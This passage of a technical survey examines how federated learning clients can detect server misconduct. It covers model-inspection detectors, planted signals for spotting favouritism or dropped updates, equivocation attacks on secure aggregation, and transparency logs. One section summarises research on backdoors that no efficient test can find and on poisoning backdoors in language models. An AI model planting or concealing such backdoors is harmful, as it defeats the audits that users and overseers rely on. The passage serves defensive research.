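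The detectors caught every attack in all 22 combinations. In 19 of them, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest rounds. In the other three, all with ten clients, the false-alarm rates were 7.3%, 24.3% and 33.9%. With more cautious thresholds, the two highest rates fell to 3.7% and 4.1%, and the detectors still caught nearly every attack.

Even a false-alarm rate of 4.1% would be a nuisance. If a hospital takes part in 200 rounds and the server attacks once, the hospital should expect about eight false alarms besides the real one, so only about one alarm in nine would be genuine. At a rate of 0.1%, which is closer to most of the paper's results, about five in six would be genuine. A hospital loses little by skipping a few rounds, but it would be unwise to accuse the server based on one alarm.

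These results contradict much earlier opinion. According to Wang and Li, studies of such attacks often asserted that clients couldn't reliably tell a manipulated model from a normally trained one. Garov and colleagues thought tracking the loss was unlikely to expose SEER, because the loss on one client's data fluctuates even when the overall loss is falling, and one manipulated round is enough to steal data. Carletti and colleagues avoid much of the fluctuation by testing both models on the same examples, and they need only one round. The earlier claim looks wrong for the four attacks they studied.

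That claim may still prove right for attacks that nobody has built yet. Carletti and colleagues used the attackers' published code and settings, which weren't designed with these detectors in mind. SEER's designers knew about D-SNR and found a way round it, and someone could try the same with the loss and gradient checks. Carletti and colleagues note that future attackers would have to keep a model's behaviour consistent with honest training. Nobody has yet shown whether an attacker could do that and still extract the data.

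The detectors also suit hospitals better than phones. A client that has never taken part has no earlier model, so in the paper it compares the new model with an untrained one or a public pre-trained one. This works for spotting an attack, but an honest model late in training also behaves very differently from an untrained one and might trigger a false alarm. That case would almost never have come up in the paper's simulations, because 30% of clients take part in each round and a client has less than one chance in a thousand of missing the first 20. A phone among millions may well join for the first and only time at round 300. The times in the table also come from a data-centre processor, and a phone would take longer.

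### What an alarm can prove

An alarm shows that a model is abnormal, but not who made it so or why. Garov and colleagues stress that a high D-SNR indicates vulnerability, not necessarily malice, since an ordinary network that has overfitted can also let one example dominate the gradient. A sudden rise in the loss might come from a software fault, or from hostile clients whose updates corrupted the average. The client has reason to sit out the round in any of these cases, because its data may be at risk, but it would have to rule out the other explanations before accusing the server.

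The client would also have to convince others. Anyone with the model file can repeat the weight-structure test, but repeating the loss and gradient tests requires the client's private examples and its previous model, which a sceptical partner might suspect the client of choosing to support its claim. Even the model file is weak evidence if the server didn't sign it, because the client could have altered it. A signed model with a layer of identical neurons would be much stronger evidence. It would show that the manipulated model came from the server, although an intruder or a rogue employee could have been responsible.

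None of these checks helps a client whose update the server dropped or underweighted, because the new model is still an ordinary average. To look for its own contribution, a client has to prepare its update before sending it, for example by planting a signal in it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some backdoors, there is a theoretical barrier to building better detectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. On all other applications the model performs as well as an honestly trained one, so testing its accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

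Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|P(T(h) = 1) − P(T(h̃) = 1)| is negligible

where T = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. In other words, no test that runs in a reasonable time raises the alarm noticeably more often for backdoored models than for honest ones. "Negligible" has a technical meaning: the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the problem's size.

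How much Goldwasser and colleagues can prove about backdoors depends on the tester's access to the model. If the tester can only submit inputs and observe the answers, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. The backdoor is a small signature checker added alongside the model, and the checker controls the output when part of the input is a valid signature. But a client in federated learning receives the weights, and someone who read them might find the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise.

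The result that matters more to clients holds even when the test can read every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The trainer follows the agreed procedure, except that it draws the random numbers from a doctored source. For one version of the network, telling the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems, on which cryptographers base many schemes meant to resist quantum computers. For a second version, it would require finding a faint pattern hidden in random data, which is assumed to be difficult.

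Both types of network are far simpler than those that hospitals and phone makers train. In federated learning, clients usually keep adjusting all the weights for hundreds of rounds, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their hidden-layer backdoors would survive this training. They proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training never changes it, which would preserve a signature-based backdoor. But a client would notice such a network during federated training because the client's update would be zero, so a server could more safely make the change in the finished model.

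For a client, the theorem means that passing every test doesn't prove a model clean. It doesn't mean that all backdoors are undetectable, and it doesn't cover data-extraction attacks, which need the model to produce unusual updates. Rizzini and colleagues take it as a reason to demand evidence about how a model was trained, because examining the finished model can't replace that evidence. That seems right in principle, though nobody has proved the theorem for the networks these projects use.

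*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only by choosing the labels of some examples. The model has to learn the backdoor's trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the full weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn. The defender does need examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. The result applies to a client that only mislabels its data, but not to a server, which can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, as is done to insert the cryptographic backdoors.

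A client can weaken some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which averages the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input so that a tiny change to the input has little effect. The method fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate. They also discuss having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would have to show that the random numbers used in training were properly generated, or the client would have to supply them, because a trainer that followed the rest of the procedure could still plant a backdoor by choosing those numbers.

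## Testing whether the server used the client's update

A client can test whether the server used its update by adding a pattern to it that other clients' updates are unlikely to contain, then looking for that pattern in the next model.

Averaging determines how strong the signal should be. Suppose 20 clients have equal weight and one of them plants a signal of strength 1 in its update. If the server averages honestly, the new model carries the signal at strength 1/20. If the server drops the update, the strength is 0. If the server sends the client a model built only from that client's update, the strength is 1.

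In 2026, El Mestari and colleagues treated a signal stronger than the honest value as a warning that the server is favouring the client, while Qin and colleagues treated a missing signal as evidence that the server left out the client's update. Omission is harder to detect because the honest value, 0.05, is much closer to 0 than to 1.

### A private model for one client

A server that favours a client may be trying to extract that client's data. In the attack that El Mestari and colleagues call targeted overfitting, the server averages all the updates and sends the result to most of the clients, who notice nothing. For the target, it builds a separate model from the target's own update, sometimes together with the updates of a few other targets. The target trains this model and returns it, and the server repeats the process each round. Because the other clients' data no longer balance the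 target's, the model gradually memorises the target's records.

The server can then run a membership inference attack to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. A correct guess about a hospital's data may reveal that someone was a patient there. El Mestari and colleagues measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random training record higher than a random record that wasn't used in training. Pure guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

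| Images | AUC with honest averaging | AUC with a private model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.511 | 0.701 |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 0.504 | 0.655 |
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 0.751 | 0.969 |

The tissue model leaked a good deal even with an honest server. For the other two datasets, there was almost no leakage without the attack, but the attack made it a real risk.

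El Mestari and colleagues conclude that clients need no test for this attack under secure aggregation, because the masks wouldn't cancel in a sum that left out part of the cohort. But this assumes that the clients in the cohort are real, and a server could fill the rest of the target's cohort with fake ones.

Without secure aggregation, a client might measure how far the model it gets back is from the one it sent. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00 and the client's training moves it to 2.40. An honest server that averages the updates might return 2.04, which is 0.36 away, while a dishonest server that uses only that client's update returns 2.40, which is zero away. But with an adaptive optimiser, the dishonest server might return 2.10, which is 0.30 away and looks much like the honest result.

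### Three tests for favouritism

El Mestari and colleagues propose three planted signals that a client can use without help from other clients.

For the first, the client takes the rarest class in its data and gives some of those examples a wrong label. It trains as usual and then computes the Poison Effectiveness Score:

PES = A(local) − A(new)

A(local) is the share of these examples that the client's own model gives the wrong label just after training, and A(new) is the same share for the model the server returns. If the shares are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.80, which suggests that the other clients' updates have corrected the error. If they are 95% and 94%, the score is 0.01, which suggests that the server used little besides this client's update.

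In the trigger test, the client stamps a small mark, such as a white patch in the corner, on some of its pictures and labels them all with one chosen class. After the round, it counts how many stamped pictures the new model puts in that class. El Mestari and colleagues suggest setting the alarm level from the number of matches expected by chance. With ten classes and 20 stamped pictures, chance alone would produce about two matches. The probability of six or more is 1.1%, and of seven or more 0.2%. A client that accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 1% would therefore set the level at seven matches, or 35% of the stamped pictures.

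That calculation assumes that honest averaging removes the signal completely. In a cohort of five, the client supplies a fifth of the average, so much of the signal may survive. In the paper's experiments with one target, the best alarm levels were between 70% and 99%. A client using the 35% level would probably accuse many honest servers.

In the last test, fingerprinting, the client adds αs directly to its update, where s is a secret list of numbers and α sets the strength. It then takes the dot product of s with the change in the model to measure how much of the fingerprint remains. If the planted strength is 1 and the cohort has five members, honest averaging should leave about 0.2, so the client might raise an alarm at twice that, 0.4. The client could also compare the measured strength with the average from past rounds. But if the server has favoured the client from the start, there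 are no honest rounds for comparison.

The main experiments used five clients, including one target, and then seven, including three targets. F1, the score in the table, is a kind of average of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of attacks that cause an alarm).

| Test | F1 with one target | First detection with one target | First detection with three targets |
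|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.68–1.00 | Round 1 | Round 1, but round 10 for tissue samples |
| Trigger | 0.67–0.91 | Round 1 or 2 | Rounds 2 to 6 |
| Fingerprint | 0.80–1.00 | Round 1 | Round 8 for digits, otherwise none |

The paper's abstract gives F1 scores "up to 0.7", although most of its detailed results with one target are higher. An F1 of 0.7 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a test would score by flagging every case, if attacks and honest cases were equally common, as the accuracy figures imply. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the trigger test caught 97% of attacks but also flagged about 93% of honest cases.

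Choosing the best alarm level for each dataset raised the trigger test's F1 to between 0.95 and 0.98, but this required knowing which clients were targets, and a real client doesn't know that. The figures are also rough. For flipped labels on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the paper reports an F1 of 0.676 in one place and 1.000 in another, apparently with the same alarm level.

Detection also depends on who else is in the cohort. When the server combines the updates of several targets, their signals dilute one another, much as they would in an honest average. In that case, the trigger test's best F1 fell to 0.63–0.70, about what an alarm that always sounds would score. In an honest cohort, a client with unusual data may get a false alarm because no other client's update counteracts its signal. Results for fingerprints are especially uneven. With one target among 20 clients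 on the digits, the F1 was only about 0.50, which El Mestari and colleagues attribute to a poorly chosen alarm level.

The tests do little damage to the model's accuracy if few clients use them. When one of 20 clients ran a test, the loss was negligible. When ten clients each flipped 35% of the labels in their rarest class, accuracy on the tissue samples fell by about two percentage points.

None of the three tests detects when the server drops the client's update. The new model then contains no trace of the signal, and under all three tests, a missing signal counts as a sign of honest averaging.

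### Looking for a missing signal

Qin and colleagues designed their method for institutions that hire an outside server. Before training, each client secretly receives a different turn to plant a signal, so only one client does so in each round, and the server doesn't know which. Signals planted by several clients at once might interfere with each other. If the server knew which client was testing it, it could include that client and drop others.

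The tester first computes its ordinary gradient g. It applies g to the current model to estimate what the next model will look like, and calculates from that estimate a second gradient b, which would teach the model to recognise a trigger. The trigger is a patch of two by two pixels, with a position and colour known only to the client, which stamps it on 10% of its pictures and labels them with a class of its choice. The client then sends

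g + αb

where α is a boost to offset the averaging. After an honest average over n clients, the signal has weight α/n. Qin and colleagues used α = 10, which restores the signal to full strength with ten clients but to only a tenth of it with a hundred. They also used a learning rate for the trigger 50 to 200 times the ordinary one.

When the new model arrives, the client checks what share of its stamped pictures the model puts in the chosen class, and accepts the round if the share is at least 70%. Qin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The share was consistently above 70% in honest rounds and fell to about 10% when the server dropped the testing client's update.

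The signal has to fade before the same client's next turn, because each client keeps the same trigger throughout. If an old signal remained, the client could mistake it for the new one and fail to notice that the server had left out its update. Qin and colleagues rely on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what later training doesn't reinforce. In their tests, the trigger stayed below the 70% level unless the client planted it again.

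At the end, each institution trains its copy of the model on clean data to remove any remaining signals. Accuracy is then close to that of ordinary federated averaging. The institutions don't send these last changes to the server, so their final models differ slightly.

Checking for a planted signal took between 0.39 and 1.03 seconds a round, depending on the network. LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme, took 99 to 1,877 times as long in the same tests, but it verifies the sum of all the updates, whereas a planted signal tests whether the server included one of them. Cryptographic checks are also becoming more efficient. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes one whose messages don't grow with the size of the model.

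### How often a random test catches an omission

Suppose the server drops a fraction ρ of the clients in each of k rounds. Qin and colleagues give the probability that at least one omission falls on that round's tester as

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If the server drops 10% of the clients in each of 100 rounds, P is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The paper's headline figure comes from compounding the chance of detection over many rounds in this way, and is not a measured detection rate. The formula also assumes that the test never errs.

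A single omission is much easier to hide. If the server drops one client in one round, ρ is 1/n and k is 1, so the chance of detection is 1/n, or 10% with ten hospitals and 1% with a hundred clients. The omission goes undetected if a different client is testing that round, because that client finds its own signal as expected.

The formula treats each round as an independent random draw, but the rota is fixed and repeats every n rounds. If the server drops the same client in k consecutive rounds, the chance of catching it is k/n for k up to n. The table compares the two calculations for a server that doesn't know the rota.

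| What the server does | Formula | Fixed rota |
|---|---|---|
| Drops one of 10 hospitals in one round | 10% | 10% |
| Drops the same hospital in 5 consecutive rounds | 41% | 50% |
| Drops the same hospital in 10 consecutive rounds | 65% | 100% |
| Drops one of 100 clients in one round | 1% | 1% |

The rota therefore works better than the formula against a server that cheats repeatedly without knowing the testing order, but much worse if the server learns the order. In Qin and colleagues' design, the tester announces whether it accepts the round. If the server can see who made the announcement, it knows that this client will test again exactly n rounds later. After one full cycle, it has the whole rota and could drop a hospital in nine rounds out of ten without risk of detection. Drawing a new tester at random each round would prevent this, as would announcing the results anonymously.

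Some misconduct would go undetected even with a test in every round. A server might reduce a client's weight but keep it high enough for the trigger to stay above 70%. It might also include every update correctly and then add a change of its own, such as a backdoor, that leaves the trigger intact.

### Honest servers that fail the test

A server that defends itself against hostile clients may unintentionally remove the signal. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, includes an attack similar to Qin and colleagues' signal. In this attack, clients plant a trigger by sending greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The table gives the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 under five rules for combining updates.

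| Combining rule | Trigger success |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% |
| Krum, which favours updates close to the others | 75.8% |
| Median of each parameter | 49.8% |
| Mean without extreme values | 0.8% |
| Limit on the size of updates | 0.0% |

The attack isn't identical to the test, so these figures are only a guide. But at an alarm level of 70%, an honest server that used any of the last three rules would appear to have dropped the update. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the same rule would probably remove the signal every time.

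Strengthening the signal can make it easier for the server to filter out. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, two of 30 clients trained a language model on watermarked text. With plain averaging, the final model showed the watermark so clearly that chance would produce such a result about once in 10²⁴ trials. When the server filtered out unusual updates, the watermark became undetectable, while the model's loss rose by at most 0.34%. In a related experiment, 21.6% of updates with a weak watermark passed the filter, but only 0.7% of those with the strongest watermark did. The server in that study used the filter to remove the watermark, but an honest server might use the same filter to stop poisoning.

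Some servers also clean the model after combining the updates. In one example from *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), fine-tuning on 2,000 examples removed a backdoor that one client in 20 had planted. A client could account for such cleaning or filtering only if the server disclosed it.

Differential privacy causes a different problem, because its noise can hide the signal. *CANIFE* (2022), which measures how much a model leaks, offers a way to calculate the effect. Suppose a client devotes its whole update to the signal, and the update has the maximum allowed length C and is at right angles to all the others. The server adds noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the sum. Measured along the signal's direction, the sum is centred on C if the server included the update and on 0 if it didn't, with standard deviation σ in both cases. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 99% of omissions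 if σ is a quarter of C, but only 13% if σ is twice C.

Without such noise, even a faint fingerprint can be easy to find. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) uses the fact that a random direction in a large model is almost at right angles to any unrelated direction. With d parameters, the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.001 for a million parameters, so a cosine of 0.005 would be five standard deviations from zero. Fingerprints might therefore reveal omissions without a large boost, although El Mestari and colleagues tested them only for favouritism.

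The results can also mislead when several clients test at once. El Mestari and colleagues suggest that targets could agree on one trigger, so that their signals reinforce each other in the private model. But if half of an honest cohort planted the same trigger, the trigger would also survive honest averaging, and each tester might wrongly conclude that the server was favouring it.

A client testing the server can look like an attacker, since flipped labels and hidden triggers are standard poisoning methods. El Mestari and colleagues warn that a server with strict filters may flag or exclude honest clients that use these methods for testing. They propose future work on signals that stay within the normal variation between updates. A cap on update size also makes testing harder, because a client must either exceed the cap or shrink its real contribution to make room for the signal. Hospitals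 could avoid some of these disputes by writing the tests into their agreement, including who may run them and how strong the signals may be.

### Why the result convinces only the client

Suppose a hospital says that it planted a trigger and that the new model doesn't respond to it. Its partners have no evidence beyond this claim that it planted the trigger. It could have sent an ordinary update, or its own software could have failed. A signal that is too strong is also easy to fake, since a client could boost it until it survived honest averaging. If the server hadn't signed the model, the client could also train the trigger into its own copy.

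Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider a similar dispute, in which someone wants to prove that a company trained a model on their data. They argue that the evidence is convincing only if the accuser can put a limit on the test's false-positive rate, the chance of accusing an innocent company. One way is to choose a pattern at random from a set X, insert it in the data before training, and later rank every pattern in X by how well the model fits it. If the model had no exposure to the chosen pattern, then

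P(chosen pattern ranks in the top k) ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of patterns in the set. With 1,000 patterns, the chosen one would come first by luck at most once in 1,000 trials.

A hospital could adapt this by publishing a commitment to its random choice before the round, perhaps in a public log. If the pattern later ranked first of 1,000, its partners would have good evidence that the server had used the hospital's update. A rank of 600th would be much weaker evidence that the server had omitted the update, because the partners would expect a similar rank if the hospital had never planted the pattern.

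A commitment doesn't prevent an accuser from choosing a misleading trigger in advance, either. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied disputes over stolen models, in which the accuser shows that a suspect model gives the same odd answers to secret images as the accuser's own model. They assumed that the accuser had to make a timestamped commitment to the images before the suspect model existed, but they could still prepare images that many independently trained models misclassified. On CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different design and different training data gave the incriminating answer for 69% to 94% of the images, depending on the method used to make them. A client could use such images to accuse an honest server of favouring that client.

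Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge could choose the images, or test the accuser's images on models the judge has trained independently. In a hospital consortium, a neutral partner could draw the pattern at random and give it to the testing hospital before the round. This would show the other partners that the hospital hadn't chosen a misleading pattern, but not whether it had planted the pattern in its update.

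To prove that its update contained the planted signal and reached the server, the hospital would have to commit to the complete update, and the server would have to sign a receipt for it. An auditor could later open the commitment and check that the signal was there at the agreed strength, although this would reveal an update that secure aggregation was meant to keep private. The auditor would also need a signed copy of the new model and the exact combining rule to work out whether an honest server would have preserved the signal. Then a missing signal could support a serious complaint. But once the hospital has committed to its update and the server has acknowledged receiving it, a cryptographic proof of inclusion would show more directly whether the server used the update, without planting false patterns in a medical model.

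## Checking that every client received the same model

A server equivocates when it sends different models to different clients. A client can't detect this on its own because it receives only one model and has nothing to compare it with. Inspecting the model helps only the clients that receive a strange one, and a server may send its victim an ordinary model while tampering with everyone else's.

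### Isolating one client in a sum

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that equivocation can defeat secure aggregation. The masks hide each client's update, but the server chooses the model from which the client computes it. The server sends the target the ordinary model and sends everyone else a model altered so that training produces an update of zero, whatever data they hold. Secure aggregation then adds only zeros to the target's update, so the sum the server receives is that update.

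In the earlier four-client example, the honest updates add up to 1.2. If every client but the first returns zero, the sum is 0.8, which is the first client's update. A larger cohort gives no protection, because the additional clients would also return zero. The attack needs only one round and no fake clients, and it works even if the secure aggregation is perfect.

Each of the other clients could notice that its whole update is zero, which almost never happens in ordinary training, and refuse to send it. The server would then have too few participants to remove the masks. But Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of the attack that suppresses only a tiny part of the other clients' updates, as little as two parameters. Two extra zeros don't stand out, because updates from a well-trained model already contain many. The server uses the suppressed part to learn whether a particular picture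 was in the target's training batch. In tests on small photographs, it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures.

Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem, even if the clients add the noise themselves. Their noise blurs the target's update and reduces accuracy, but the server still knows whose update it is. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists the attack as a threat and recommends checking that all clients have the same model.

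### Masks that cancel only if the models match

Pasquini and colleagues proposed a remedy that builds this check into secure aggregation. Normally, each pair of clients derives its shared mask from a secret s alone. In the modified version, each client computes the mask as F(s, w), where w is the model it received. F is a pseudorandom function: its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know s, and changing w gives an unrelated output. For clients A and B, the two masks contribute

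F(s, w_A) − F(s, w_B)

to the sum. This is zero if both clients have the same model. If they don't, a random-looking number remains.

Suppose the server targets hospital A, whose update multiplied by its number of records is 400. Hospitals B and C receive the altered model and produce zeros. With ordinary masks, the server would get a sum of 400. With masks that depend on the model, it gets something else:

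| Hospital | Update × records | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +750 (with B) +210 (with C) | 1,360 |
| B | 0 | −320 (with A) +140 (with C) | −180 |
| C | 0 | −905 (with A) −140 (with B) | −1,045 |
| Sum | 400 | −265 | 135 |

B and C have the same model, so their shared mask of 140 cancels. The masks they share with A don't cancel, and the server can't work out the remaining −265 without the hospitals' secrets.

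This adds no round of communication. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) similarly mixes a hash of the model into the value from which each pair of clients derives its mask. Both methods require clients to know one another's genuine public keys, because otherwise the server could impersonate them.

The remedy protects the target's data but produces no evidence against the server. A server that ends up with 135 can abandon the round and blame the network, and the clients may never learn what happened. Even if they learn that the masks failed to cancel, they can't tell whether the server sent different models or one download was corrupted.

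### Schemes that alert the clients

Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, designed a scheme that tells clients when their models differ. It places several intermediate servers, which different cloud companies might run, between the clients and the main server. The main server sends each client the model w directly. It also picks a random number s and computes

R = H(w) + s and S = MAC(s, w)

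where H is a hash function and MAC is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone who knows the key s can compute. The main server gives R and S to the intermediate servers, which pass them on to the clients. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model from R to recover s, computes the tag and compares it with S. A client with a different model gets the wrong key and therefore the wrong tag.

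A dishonest main server might try to prepare a matching R and S for each model. To prevent this, clients also compare the tags they receive from all the intermediate servers. The scheme works as long as at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest.

In tests with 50,000 parameters and ten intermediate servers, the check took a client about 3.8 milliseconds a round, whether there were 500 or 1,000 clients. The client receives another pair of values for each additional intermediate server. The rest of the scheme uses far more bandwidth, because a client sends a masked copy of its whole update to every intermediate server and to the main one. With 64-bit numbers, those eleven copies total 4.4 megabytes, compared with 0.4 for one.

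A client that finds a mismatch still can't prove who caused it. The main server signs its message to the intermediate servers, but they forward the contents to clients without the signature. The main server's operator could therefore claim that an intermediate server altered the values. Forwarding the signature would help and add little overhead, but the signed message would also have to state the round, which it doesn't in the published protocol.

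In *Armadillo* (2025), each client instead sends a hash of its model to a few helper clients, which exclude anyone whose hash differs from the majority's. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the target's model differs from the other clients', so the helpers would exclude the target and the server would not receive its update. But a server could also exploit this check to exclude a client by sending it a slightly different model.

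In *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), small committees of clients check that they received the same model before they compute anything, and stop if they didn't. The check is useful because the system hides the model's weights from the clients. A client's total computation, including this protection against malicious parties, took less than 700 milliseconds per training step on handwritten digits.

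### Comparing hashes directly

A simpler method is for hospitals to compare hashes of the model file. Each hospital computes a hash, typically 64 characters long, and emails it to the others or reads it out over the phone. If the hashes differ, the hospitals received different files. This would expose the private models in El Mestari and colleagues' attack, and hospitals would not have to plant signals or choose an alarm level.

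If the server sends a different model to just one client, that client can discover this by comparing hashes with a single honest partner. The other clients are less likely to notice, because they would have to compare with that particular client. In a cohort of 100, another client that checks three random partners has only a 3 in 99 chance of finding the discrepancy.

Phones would have to exchange hashes of the models they received through the server, which could replace an honest client's hash with the one the victim expects. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest that each client sign its hash. The server can't alter a signed hash undetected, but exchanging hashes generally takes another round of communication, during which some phones will go offline. And if the rest of the cohort consists of fake clients, the server can sign matching hashes on their behalf.

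The server can also sign a statement such as "In round 12 of this project, every client's model has hash X." A client that refuses to train without such a statement has a record of what the server told it. The signature doesn't stop the server from telling another client that the hash is Y, so someone still has to compare the two statements.

### Publishing the hash in a transparency log

Rizzini and colleagues suggest putting a hash of each round's result in a shared record that everyone reads. A hash has a fixed length, so the entry doesn't grow with the model or the number of clients. The record could be a transparency log, a public list where the operator can add entries but can't change or delete them without readers being able to tell.

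Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose improperly issued certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case against Symantec, a certificate issuer, in which logs contained several improper certificates. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the certificate system and notes that the same method works for other data.

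The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes. Suppose it has one entry for each of four rounds, giving the hash of that round's model:

```
              root
            /      \
           e        f
          / \      / \
         a   b    c   d
         |   |    |   |
round:   1   2    3   4
```

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries. The operator hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f. It then hashes e and f together to get the root, which it signs. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

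To check round 3, a client hashes the model it received and builds the log entry for that round. It then asks for an inclusion proof, which here is the hashes d and e. The client hashes its entry to get c, hashes c with d to get f, and hashes e with f to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, the log contains the entry. The client doesn't need the other entries, and a proof for a log of 10,000 rounds would need only about 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

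A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. After round 3, the root was the hash of e and c. Once the log has four entries, a client that kept this root asks for c, d and e. It combines e and c to reproduce the old root, then uses all three values to compute the new one. If the operator had meanwhile changed the entry for round 1, no single value of e would fit both roots.

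Browsers generally don't request inclusion proofs, partly because the request would reveal which websites a person visits. This is less of a problem in federated learning, since every client in a round asks about the same model. A request reveals only that the client is taking part, which the server already knows.

### How a log can show two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing the victim one with hash X for round 3 and everyone else one with hash Y. Each tree has valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because the proofs compare a reader's latest view only with what that reader saw before. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can do this, so readers must trust the operator unless they have another safeguard.

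A second log doesn't help much if the same organisation runs both, a problem that *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) raises for software updates. Protected hardware alone is also not enough. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator could run two genuine logs on such hardware, record events in one and show users the other. The paper's system gives each log a unique key, so users can check that they are reading the log in which the service records its events.

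As a safeguard, readers can compare the signed roots they have seen, a practice researchers call gossip. They need a channel the operator doesn't control, and *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) warns that later comparisons can't reach a client that remains isolated. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using people's existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app. Partners in a hospital consortium already know one another, but a phone user in a cohort of thousands probably has no contact with anyone else in it.

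Comparing roots also can't reveal an entry that is missing from every version of the tree. In Certificate Transparency, the log first signs a promise to add a certificate, and it could then leave the certificate out while still showing all readers the same root. Treitz's formal analysis found that gossip doesn't remove the need to trust the log, but that checking the log's signed promises against its contents can. In federated learning, clients can detect the equivalent omission by asking for an inclusion proof for their own model before they train on it.

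*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes witnesses, independent parties that check the log for its readers. In a typical arrangement, a witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after seeing a valid consistency proof. Clients accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, so they can rely on the witnesses instead of contacting one another.

Suppose four organisations act as witnesses, at most one of them is dishonest, and clients require three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least two of the four witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two would be honest, and an honest witness never signs both, so the operator can't get two conflicting histories accepted. If clients required only two signatures, the operator could show each history to a different pair of witnesses.

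### Two signatures that prove the fault

Equivocation is the easiest kind of server misconduct to attribute. Suppose hospital A has a statement signed by the server that every client's model in round 12 has hash X, and hospital B has one that gives hash Y. Anyone with the server's public key can check both signatures and see that the statements contradict each other. Neither hospital could have forged the server's signature, and the hospitals don't have to reveal their updates, patient records or even the models.

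Other clients' updates might cause a model inspection to raise an alarm or a planted signal to go missing, but they can't produce two different signed hashes for what should be a single model. This proof also holds even if the accuser has a grudge or a faulty computer.

The signed statements must identify the project and the round, or the server could say that two conflicting statements refer to different models. They must also say that the hash applies to all clients. An honest server that crashes and restarts round 12 with a corrected model could sign two different hashes for that round, so each attempt needs its own number. The clients also need reliable evidence that the public key belongs to the server, such as a contract that lists it.

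The proof shows that the server's key signed contradictory statements, but not why. The cause could be a software fault or a thief with the key. A contract can make the operator answerable for anything its key signs, whatever the cause. The two hashes also don't show which model was manipulated, or whether the server learned anything from the difference. The hospitals would have to examine the files to find out.

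Two conflicting signed roots from a log can serve as proof in the same way. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) calls them strong evidence that anyone who receives them can check. The check is straightforward if both roots cover the same number of entries. If they don't, someone has to ask the operator for a consistency proof, and a dishonest operator may not reply. The paper notes that an unresponsive log leaves no tangible evidence of malice, since the cause could be an ordinary failure. A server can likewise avoid producing conflicting signatures by signing nothing, so clients should decline to train on an unsigned model.

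### When a matching hash is not enough

A server may send clients different models for good reasons, such as adapting the model to a region or a hospital's patients, or giving older phones a smaller version. The server could publish one hash for each group, together with the rule that assigns clients to groups. But a group with only one member would let the server isolate that client openly. It's safer to send everyone the same model and let each client adapt its own copy locally.

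In asynchronous training, clients start and finish at different times, so the server combines updates computed from different versions of the model, and masks tied to a single version wouldn't cancel. Pasquini and colleagues considered finding an efficient solution for such systems an open problem. A log could list every approved version, but the server might still choose which client received which one.

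A company that both runs the server and writes the phone's software, as Google does for Gboard, could leave out the check or have the app accept any result. A log with independent witnesses protects the phone's owner only if the app consults it.

A model can be harmful even if every client receives the same one. SEER, the attack with a secret decoder, can extract pictures even under secure aggregation, so clients still need to inspect the model.

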